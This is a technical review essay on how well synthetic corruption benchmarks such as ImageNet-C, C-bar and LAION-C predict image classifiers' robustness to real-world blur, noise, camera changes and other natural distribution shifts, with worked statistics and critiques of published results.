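Hendrycks and Dietterich expected that progress on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains", because its corruptions are numerous and diverse. Mintun and colleagues' results weaken that inference for networks trained with augmentation. If error depends on how close the nearest training image is to the corruption, a method can score well by imitating the benchmark, even if its designers did not intend it to. Because ImageNet-C has only 15 corruptions, choosing among many augmentation schemes by their ImageNet-C scores would favour schemes that resemble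 those corruptions.

The evidence is limited. The distance does not apply to training on stylised images, which lost two thirds of its gain on C-bar even though the images look nothing like the test corruptions. Ten corruptions are also a small sample, and leaving one out changed the results considerably, so another ten might give a different ranking.

If a network needs only a few similar examples, an augmentation scheme that produces many different changes is more likely to cover a corruption nobody planned for. Mintun and colleagues make this point, and they found that adding dissimilar changes to a scheme does little harm as long as a similar one remains. The last two rows of the table show that wide coverage can bring real gains on unfamiliar corruptions. Gains that come from resemblance are still useful to someone whose camera produces one of the covered corruptions.

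But breadth has to be tested, because AutoAugment also contains many kinds of changes and gained almost nothing once blue sample noise was excluded. Mintun and colleagues suggest developing a method on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar set. They consider ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

Some researchers now report results on both ImageNet-C and C-bar. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses both in studying which image changes preserve the correct label. The paper describes C-bar's corruptions as chosen from a larger set of real-world ones, but all 30 candidates were computer-generated.

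Researchers still commonly check for overlap by comparing the names of augmentations and test corruptions. In their tests on noisy CIFAR-10 images, Cohen and Gilmore point out that AugMix adds no pixel noise and that they do not test the brightness and contrast corruptions that AugMix matches. However, AugMix includes solarising, which overlaps with impulse noise, one of their three test corruptions. Both networks they compare had the same augmentation, so this overlap is more likely to raise both accuracies than to create the difference between them.

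In a blur-and-noise test, the overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions is often obvious, because Gaussian noise is a common augmentation. A tester can add a condition that the training did not include, such as noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels or a blur kernel of a different shape. If a noise-trained network loses its advantage under the new condition, the advantage was probably specific to the noise used in training.

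## Judging whether synthetic scores predict natural shifts

A network can improve on ImageNet-C, and even on corruptions unlike those it trained on, without improving on unaltered photographs. In 2020, two groups tested whether robustness to corruptions carries over to natural distribution shifts and reached opposite conclusions. Taori and colleagues found that it rarely did. Hendrycks and colleagues responded with new sets of photographs and called their results a "resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks". Much of the disagreement arose because the two groups measured robustness differently and chose different natural shifts.

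### Effective robustness

Accurate networks tend to do better than inaccurate ones on every test set, shifted or not. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network with 80% accuracy on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones, and another with 90% and 76%. The second network is slightly better on the shifted images, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

Effective robustness is a network's accuracy under a shift minus the accuracy that its performance on ordinary images predicts:

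$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on ordinary images, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on shifted images, and $\beta$ is the prediction. Taori and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. They take only standard models, which are networks trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set without any method for improving robustness.
2. They convert each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
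3. They fit a straight line, $\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=a\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+b$.
4. For any other network, they read the predicted logit off this line and convert it back to an accuracy.

Suppose $a=1$ and $b=-0.6$. A network with 76% accuracy on ordinary images has a logit of 1.15, so its predicted logit under the shift is 0.55, which corresponds to 63.5% accuracy. For a network with 80% accuracy on ordinary images, the prediction is 68.7%. If a new training method raises a network from 76% to 80% on ordinary images and from 63.5% to 70% on shifted ones, its effective robustness is 1.3 points. The other 5.2 points of the gain on shifted images are what the line predicts for any standard network that improves from 76% to 80% on ordinary images.

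The whole gain of 6.5 points is the relative robustness, $\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is the network after the change. A useful method should have positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a network gets credit for a video frame only if it labels that frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, because adversarial training had lowered their accuracy so much that ordinary networks still did better.

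The straight line fits ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2=1.00$) and ObjectNet well (0.95). It does not fit ImageNet-A, whose collectors kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance there, while accuracy rises quickly among stronger ones, so Taori and colleagues fit a separate line on each side of ResNet-50.

### Corruption robustness across 204 models

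Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a method for improving robustness and 30 trained on far more data, which adds up to 194 rather than 204. The test conditions covered 38 types of corruption, counting in-memory and JPEG versions separately, and seven natural shifts.

The table gives the correlations between robustness to synthetic changes and effective robustness on four of the natural test sets. The last two sets consist of single video frames.

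| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A network's average score on corruptions is thus a poor predictor of its performance on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlations for video frames are much higher, and Taori and colleagues do not settle why. Video often contains motion blur and compression, so these frames may look more like the corruptions. Training results on YTBB-Robust are consistent with this. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 6.3 points there, 5.4 of them beyond the prediction, and one trained on images with Gaussian noise gained 4.0 points, with an effective robustness of 3.6. But the gains were not consistent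 across the other natural test sets, and YTBB-Robust has only 2,530 images, in categories that match ImageNet's poorly.

The correlation on ImageNetV2 is low partly because the networks differ little in effective robustness there. Among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main outliers that Taori and colleagues name had an effective robustness of only 1 to 2 points, which came from extra training data. With differences this small, sampling error hides much of any real relationship. Whatever the true correlation, corruption training brought hardly any gain on ImageNetV2.

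Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness changes or Gaussian blur, predicted results on ImageNetV2 and similar test sets better than the average over all corruptions did. Yet networks trained on those two corruptions gained little effective robustness. A synthetic score can therefore help predict which existing network will do well on natural shifts, even if training on that corruption helps little.

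Robustness also transferred poorly from one corruption to another. Taori and colleagues trained several ResNet-50s for 120 epochs, each on one corruption or a few, with a random severity for every image. With some exceptions, the networks became robust only to the corruptions they were trained on. This agrees with the evidence that gains depend on how closely the training images resemble the test images. Rusak and colleagues got broader gains from Gaussian noise, but they fine-tuned an existing network with noise of one well-chosen strength.

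### A thousand photographs with real blur

Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes and called the set Real Blurry Images. This set is the most direct natural counterpart to the convolution part of the convolution-plus-noise model.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The synthetic blur figure is the average error over ImageNet-C's four blur corruptions, and the last column gives error on ImageNet-R. All the models except the one in the last row are versions of ResNet-50.

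| Network | Clean images | Synthetic blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K (ten times the data) | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| Added attention layers | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Stylised images | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
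| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 |

The published table has a mistake in the ResNet-152 row. Its entries for the four blurs are 67, 81, 66 and 74, which are corruption errors, or percentages of AlexNet's error, whereas the other rows contain raw errors. The four entries average 72, but the table gives their mean as 58. The mean is right, because multiplying the entries by AlexNet's raw errors gives an average of 58.2. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the same researchers, repeats the table with the same four entries.

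Every method that lowered the error on synthetic blur also lowered it on real blur. Across the nine networks other than the adversarially trained one, the two errors have a correlation of 0.94, and the fitted line has a slope of 0.32. The rank correlation is 0.92. The agreement does not depend on the best network, which combines DeepAugment and AugMix. Also leaving out that network gives a correlation of 0.92 and a slope of 0.40. Adding the adversarially trained network to the original nine raises the slope from 0.32 to 0.63 and lowers the correlation to 0.87, but that network also does badly on clean images, so its errors are weak evidence about blur in particular.

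The ranking of the networks therefore carried over to real blur much better than the size of the gains. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on synthetic blur by 20 points but the error on real blur by only 7. One likely reason is that the Flickr photographs differ from ImageNet in more than blur. They may show objects half hidden or from odd angles, and better training on blur would not correct the errors this causes. Another is that the benchmark includes stronger blur than most uploaded photographs have. No sharp versions of the photographs exist for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the 58.7% error comes from blur.

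Differences in accuracy on clean images, the confounder that Taori and colleagues warn about, do not explain the result. Across the same nine networks, error on clean images correlates at only 0.25 with error on real blur. The network with the lowest error on real blur is slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images.

### How much 1,000 photographs can settle

With an error rate near 55%, a set of 1,000 images gives a 95% interval of about ±3.1 points. Four of the networks have errors between 54.2% and 54.8% on real blur, so a set of this size is too small to rank them reliably.

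Testing two networks on the same photographs compares them more precisely than testing each on a separate set. If exactly one of the networks is right on $D$ of the photographs, the 95% interval for the difference in their number of correct answers is about $\pm1.96\sqrt D$. At $D=200$ this is ±28 photographs, or ±2.8 points, compared with ±4.3 points for separate sets.

The 7-point gain from DeepAugment and AugMix amounts to 70 photographs, well outside either interval. The gain from speckle noise was only 18 photographs, which would be distinguishable from chance only if $D$ were below about 85. For that, the two networks would have to be right and wrong on nearly the same photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues report only totals, so readers can't check the value of $D$.

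### New cameras, other countries and paintings

The same augmentations helped much less with photographs of shops. For StreetView StoreFronts, Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from 200,000 Google Street View images, all taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system. Each further test set changed only the camera, only the year or only the country. The table gives error rates in per cent.

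| Test photographs | Ordinary training | Speckle noise | Stylised images | DeepAugment | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | 27.2 | 28.5 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 26.6 |
| Old camera | 28.6 | 29.5 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 28.0 |
| 2017 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 26.5 |
| 2018 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 27.7 |
| France | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 59.1 | 55.4 |

The old camera raised the ordinary network's error by 1.4 points, barely more than the sampling error of about ±1.3. Hendrycks and colleagues could find no consistent visible sign of the camera or the year in the images. This result is weak evidence against corruption training, because the camera added almost no error for the training to remove. It is also a reason not to assume that a different camera always causes a large shift.

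The shift to France was large, and none of the methods helped much. French shops differ in architecture and design, and neither blur nor noise imitates those differences. DeepAugment, one of the best methods on real blur, raised the error in France by 2.4 points.

Results were similar on DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing photographs that vary in the garment's size, visibility and viewpoint. The ordinary network's average precision was 77.6 on familiar conditions and 55.1 on changed ones. DeepAugment raised these scores to 79.7 and 56.3, so the gap between them did not shrink.

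Augmentation helped on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes stayed at about 8%. Corruption scores can therefore sometimes predict performance on a shift that looks nothing like the corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues think that networks that rely too much on texture do worse on both kinds of test.

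The mCE ranking matched the ranking on ImageNet-R less closely than it matched the ranking on real blur. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave a lower mCE than training on stylised images (65.8 against 69.3), but a higher error on ImageNet-R (62.8% against 58.5%).

The two groups agree more than their summaries suggest. Taori and colleagues also tested the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet-R and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Their negative results come mainly from ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where the objects, viewpoints and selection of images changed. Training on corruptions cannot correct for how the test images were chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate that correcting for statistical bias in the selection of ImageNetV2's images would reduce the usual loss of 11 to 14 points to 3.6.

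### Choosing corruptions that track natural shifts

A benchmark might predict natural shifts better with a different mix of corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, began with 40 candidates and measured how far training on one helps with another. Let $R_i^m$ be the accuracy of network $m$ on images with corruption $i$, divided by its accuracy on clean images. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are networks trained on corruptions 1 and 2, and $s$ is an ordinary network, the overlap between the two corruptions is

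$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{s}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{s}}+\frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{s}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

Suppose that training on blur raises $R$ for blurred images by 0.40 and training on noise raises it by 0.10. The first fraction is then 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If the second is 0.35, the overlap is their mean, 0.30.

A clustering algorithm then sorted corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six groups. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is mixed. To check the groups, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet networks lost to each corruption. The losses had an average correlation of 0.67 between corruptions in the same group and 0.10 between corruptions in different groups.

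They then built thousands of small benchmarks from corruptions picked at random from these groups. For each benchmark, they correlated the networks' average loss of accuracy on it with their loss on five natural test sets. The table compares ImageNet-C with benchmarks that contain three corruptions from every group. ImageNet-Sketch is the set of black-and-white sketches.

| Natural test set | ImageNet-C | Three corruptions from each group |
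|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.748 |

Variety mattered more than the number of corruptions. Benchmarks with six corruptions, one from each group, averaged 0.716, slightly better than ImageNet-C, which has 15. Benchmarks with six corruptions from only two groups averaged 0.668. Balance between groups also helped. When Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions in benchmarks of 12 so that some groups had many more than others, the average fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. A test with only blur and noise covers two of the six groups, so on this evidence it is a poor substitute for natural shifts in general.

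Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, whereas Taori and colleagues found 0.24. The correlations can differ this much because Laugros and colleagues use raw losses of accuracy, not effective robustness. On the invented line from earlier, a standard network with 60% accuracy on ordinary images loses 14.8 points under the shift and one with 85% loses 9.3, although both have an effective robustness of zero. If more accurate networks also lose less to corruptions, the two losses will be correlated even when no network is unusually robust.

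Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that comparing losses requires networks of similar accuracy, and say that theirs are. This is doubtful, because their networks include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on web images. Hendrycks and colleagues report a clean error of 46.2% for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at the same strength, and 17.8% for a smaller ResNeXt-101 also pretrained on web images.

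The improvement from 0.702 to 0.748 is also small for a sample of 21 networks. At that sample size, a single correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. The comparison between the benchmarks is more precise than either correlation alone because both used the same networks, but it still needs repeating on other networks.

### Real fog, snow and darkness

Driving datasets allow a closer match between synthetic and real conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks for semantic segmentation, which label every pixel of an image. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The synthetic test applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity 3, and the real test used ACDC, which contains photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog,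 rain and snow.

Across networks, the average synthetic score correlated with the ACDC score at 0.759. For matched conditions, the correlation was 0.867 between synthetic and real snow, 0.349 between synthetic and real fog, and 0.270 between the brightness corruption and real night scenes. The last pair is a poor test because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter.

Visual resemblance predicted these results poorly. The synthetic snow looks unlike real snow to a person, yet it had the highest correlation. Synthetic frost correlated more strongly with real fog (0.680) than synthetic fog did.

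Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers don't need to photograph difficult conditions to compare networks. They do not adjust for each network's score on clear images, so networks that are better overall may simply have done better on both tests. A correlation of 0.349 is also weak grounds for choosing a network to use on a foggy road.

### Photographs under controlled light

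Another approach is to photograph the same picture with different camera settings. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) did this with 2,000 ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen in a dark room. The resulting set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Its test half combines three levels each of ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting), shutter speed and aperture, with the room lights on or off. As with a synthetic corruption, every photograph has a known original, but the light, lens and sensor are real.

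They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on different sets of images and tested each version on the same 200 classes. The table gives accuracies in per cent. In the last two rows, half of the training images were photographs from the other half of ImageNet-ES.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, flips and resizing | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, plus simple colour edits | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
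| The same, plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops, flips and resizing, with camera photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All augmentations, with camera photographs | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points and lowered it on real photographs by 1.3. Baek and colleagues conclude that digital augmentations do not cover the shifts that cameras cause. But they fine-tuned on only 1,000 original pictures, far fewer than these augmentations are normally used with, and the test photographs also show only 1,000 different pictures, so the 1.3-point loss may be due to chance.

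Their other results suggest the opposite. A published ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached 61.4% over all the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With automatic exposure, the figures were 53.3% and 32.2%. Baek and colleagues list the augmented network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which might explain part of the gain. But they also say it is the network released by Hendrycks and colleagues, who report ImageNet-21K pretraining and the two augmentations as separate methods. The cause of the 11-point gain is therefore uncertain.

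An average over all the settings is a harsh score, because some photographs are too dark or too bright to show the object. The brightness of a photograph is proportional to ISO times exposure time divided by the square of the f-number, and it differs by a factor of about 160,000 between the darkest and brightest manual settings. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy ranges from 4.5% at the worst setting to 79.0% at the best with the lights on.

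Comparing chosen pairs of camera settings would test the noise model more directly. A photograph taken at ISO 250, 1/4 second and f/9 has nearly the same brightness as one taken at ISO 16,000, 1/1,000 second and f/5, but the sensor receives about 77 times as much light with the first settings. Photon noise should therefore be almost nine times as strong, relative to the signal, in the second photograph. A researcher could measure the noise in the second photograph, add Gaussian noise of the same strength to the first and check whether this reduces several networks' accuracy as much as switching to the second settings does.

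Blur is harder to study this way because the screen is flat and the picture on it stays still. A wide aperture cannot blur a distant background, and a slow shutter cannot smear a moving object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a follow-up set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that emit no light instead of a screen. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects are printed pictures, photographed under six kinds of lighting instead of two. This makes the light more realistic, but the subjects are still flat.

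### From a benchmark score to a choice of network

Suppose network A beats network B on synthetic blur and noise, so an engineer installs A in a new camera. An engineer who does this usually assumes that the synthetic corruptions affect networks in the same way as the camera's faults, that the corruptions and faults are similar in strength, and that A will therefore still beat B. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true, but the engineer needs only the last.

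The claim that a synthetic fault resembles a real one is easiest to defend when the fault is a known physical process. Synthetic blur predicted how networks ranked on real blur, whereas training on corruptions didn't help with images of French shopfronts. The driving results show that looking at the images isn't enough to establish resemblance. A better test is whether, among several networks, those that lose the most accuracy to the synthetic fault also lose the most to the real one, after allowing for their accuracy on clean images.

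A mismatch in strength mainly changes the size of the gain. Training with PRIME, for example, raised accuracy by 8 points at severity 1 and 20 at severity 5, but by only 0.9 on clean images. If one photograph in five has a fault of severity 1 and the rest are clean, the expected gain is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 2.3 points. The method is still worth using, but this gain is much smaller than the benchmark average.

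Rankings can also reverse if the mix of faults changes. In the CIFAR-10 results of Yin and colleagues, noise training raised accuracy on images with shot noise by 24 points and lowered it on low-contrast images by 25 points. If these are the only two faults, noise training improves overall accuracy on the faulty photographs only when more than 51% of them are noisy. An engineer who knows the mix can reweight the benchmark's scores to match it.

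Testing on labelled photographs from the camera itself avoids all three assumptions, and the number needed is manageable. Suppose that A is truly 3 points more accurate than B, and that exactly one of them is right on 15% of photographs. Then about 1,300 photographs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Detecting a 1-point difference would take nearly 12,000.

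## Testing models trained on web-scale data

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained only on ImageNet. Many current models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, some of them already blurred or compressed, which makes their ImageNet-C scores harder to interpret.

A corruption is a distribution shift only relative to a particular training set. If a share $q$ of the training images already have the corruption, the training distribution is

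$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-q)\,P_{\text{clean}}+q\,P_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

If no training images are corrupted ($q=0$), corrupted test images are new to the network. A collection of 400 million pictures with $q=0.001$ contains 400,000 corrupted ones, about a third of the size of the ImageNet training set. Mintun and colleagues' tests with impulse noise suggested that even a small share may be enough to make a network more robust to a corruption. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web, and some are surely blurred, so the two kinds of training set differ only in degree.

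A web-trained model may score high on ImageNet-C because it handles unfamiliar images well or because its training data included many pictures like the test images. Deliberate augmentation raises the same doubt, but anyone can read a list of augmentations, while few outsiders can search a commercial model's training data.

### Corrupted pictures in web data

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found similar images for all four groups of corruptions. Models trained on LAION have therefore probably learned from such pictures, but the search didn't measure how many there are.

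They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between datasets. A network, here a CLIP model, turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. If two datasets have mean features $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. The paper that introduced LAION-C gives no figure for clean ImageNet images, so it is unclear how much of the 40 comes from the corruptions. FID also compares whole datasets, while a model's exposure to the corruptions depends on the training images most similar to the test images.

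### The six distortions of LAION-C

LAION-C starts from 4,368 ImageNet validation images in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and tool. It applies six distortions to each image at five levels, which makes 131,040 test images. None of the distortions is a convolution or additive Gaussian noise.

| Distortion | What the program does | Level 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour | Tiles 4 → 28 pixels wide |
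| Glitched | Shifts random rectangles sideways, offsets the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 4 → 20 rectangles |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, slightly tilted line segments | 224 → 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Draws squares, circles and stars over the picture | 150 → 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes 16 × 16 pixel patches of other pictures at random places | 100 → 1,200 patches |
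| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | By 50 → 150–255 grey levels |

(The paper's text describes the mosaic numbers as tiles per side, but the caption of its table calls them tile sizes. Only tile sizes would make level 5 the hardest.)

Li and colleagues chose distortions from a larger pool to challenge current models. They then raised the top intensity level until either people or ViT-B did no better than guessing, which means 6.25% accuracy with 16 categories. ViT-B is a mid-sized vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Li and colleagues cite the low scores on LAION-C as further evidence that its images are unfamiliar, but this evidence is weak because they had selected and tuned the distortions to be hard.

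Li and colleagues ran a more informative experiment. They fine-tuned ViT-H, a large vision transformer trained on two billion LAION pictures and then on ImageNet, on 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. The distorted images therefore still contain enough information to classify most of them. The experiment also shows that exposure alone can add about 30 points to a robustness score. Corrupted pictures make up a much smaller share of the web, so their effect on ImageNet-C scores could be smaller. Measuring that effect would require removing the corrupted pictures from a web collection and training the same model again.

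### People and models on the same distorted images

Nineteen people classified LAION-C images in a darkened laboratory. Each saw 300 images with one distortion and 300 with another. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Participants practised beforehand on clean images and on distortions that were not in the test. They earned a bonus for high accuracy.

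Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the same benchmark. They also tested two multimodal models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of 48,000 images. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ViT-H | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
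| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 43.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Luminance | 63.4 | 53.1 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 |
| Shapes | 40.4 | 34.3 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 64.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 29.1 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 24.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
| Average | 55.2 | 47.0 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 |

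They conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. On mosaics, the best person is 4.4 points ahead, but a score from 300 images has a 95% interval of about ±5.6 points, so this lead could be due to chance. On vertical lines and glitched images, the scores of the best person and the best model are also too close to show which is better.

The models' higher average comes entirely from luminance, shapes and stickers. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches alone, the best people average 64.0% and EVA02-L 63.3%. The large gaps on shapes and stickers are also uncertain, because the paper's figures for ViT-H are inconsistent. Its breakdown by level averages 12% on shapes and 45% on stickers, but its main results give 64% and 25%. This inconsistency does not affect the models' lead on luminance.

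Models and people also get different images wrong. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose a person is right on 50% of images and a model on 70%. Then $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, and agreement on 65% of images gives $\kappa=0.3$. The measured values were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45. Li and colleagues suspect that models use scraps of background that people ignore, such as the water around a hidden boat. That would help on a benchmark but could mislead a model when an object appears in an unusual place.

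The two top-ranked networks, both from the EVA family, were pretrained on merged datasets of 30 and 38 million images, far fewer than ViT-H's two billion. The amount of training data alone therefore doesn't explain the ranking.

### Whether rare distortions matter in use

Cameras almost never produce images like LAION-C's mosaics, which are assembled from other photographs. An engineer whose camera blurs images could reasonably ignore LAION-C and choose a model trained on millions of blurred web pictures. For that purpose, a high ImageNet-C score is useful evidence even if it reflects the model's exposure to similar corruptions in training.

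Li and colleagues present LAION-C as a proxy for problems that nobody foresaw. This works only if models that do well on one strange distortion also tend to do well on others, and the results are mixed. A large vision transformer that OpenAI trained with CLIP scores 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, 21 points more than ConvNeXt-XXL, a convolutional network trained on LAION. But it scores about 4 points less than ConvNeXt-XXL on vertical lines and on glitched images, so which model does better depends on the distortion.

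Averages over all six distortions are steadier. Across 40 models that reached at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Ignoring ties, the benchmarks therefore order 83% of model pairs the same way. ImageNet-C thus still seems useful for ranking web-trained models, even if its scores overstate how well they would handle new distortions.

A model's average score on LAION-C is reasonable evidence of its general ability but a poor guide to how it handles any particular fault. To make a stronger case for the average, researchers would need to show that it predicts accuracy on photographs with real faults that are rare on the web, such as those caused by a cracked lens cover. Li and colleagues compare LAION-C with other benchmarks only by how widely the models' scores spread.

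### Mild noise and blur in foundation models

Training on web-scale data does not make a model immune to ordinary corruptions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six foundation models, which turn images into features that other programs use for many tasks. Four were versions of CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text, and two were versions of DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million images without labels.

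Their measure of change needs no labels. For an image $x$, they apply a corruption $P$ at five evenly spaced strengths $k$ and compute the features $f$, scaled to length 1. They then find the smallest ball that contains all these points and the original:

$$R(x)=\min_c\max_k\|f(P(x,k))-c\|.$$

The radius $R$ is 0 if the features never change and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. Two feature vectors at an angle of 60° are at distance 1 from each other, so they give a radius of 0.5.

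The next table gives the clean accuracy and the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for a CLIP model and a DINOv2 model. Food101 is a set of food photographs. The noise had $\sigma$ from 0.02 to 0.10 and the defocus disk had a radius of 1 to 5 pixels, so most settings were weaker than ImageNet-C's lowest severity.

| | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
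|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Loss under Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Loss under defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Loss under glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

Even mild defocus lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 8 points. The comparison between CLIP and DINOv2 is less informative, because the DINOv2 model has nearly four times as many parameters and used a classifier trained on labelled images, while CLIP matched each image to the names of the classes.

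Across the study's nine corruptions, the average change in features correlated with the average loss of accuracy at 0.89 to 0.94. With only nine points, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.98. The measure could still help a tester with few labels find the corruptions most likely to reduce a given model's accuracy.

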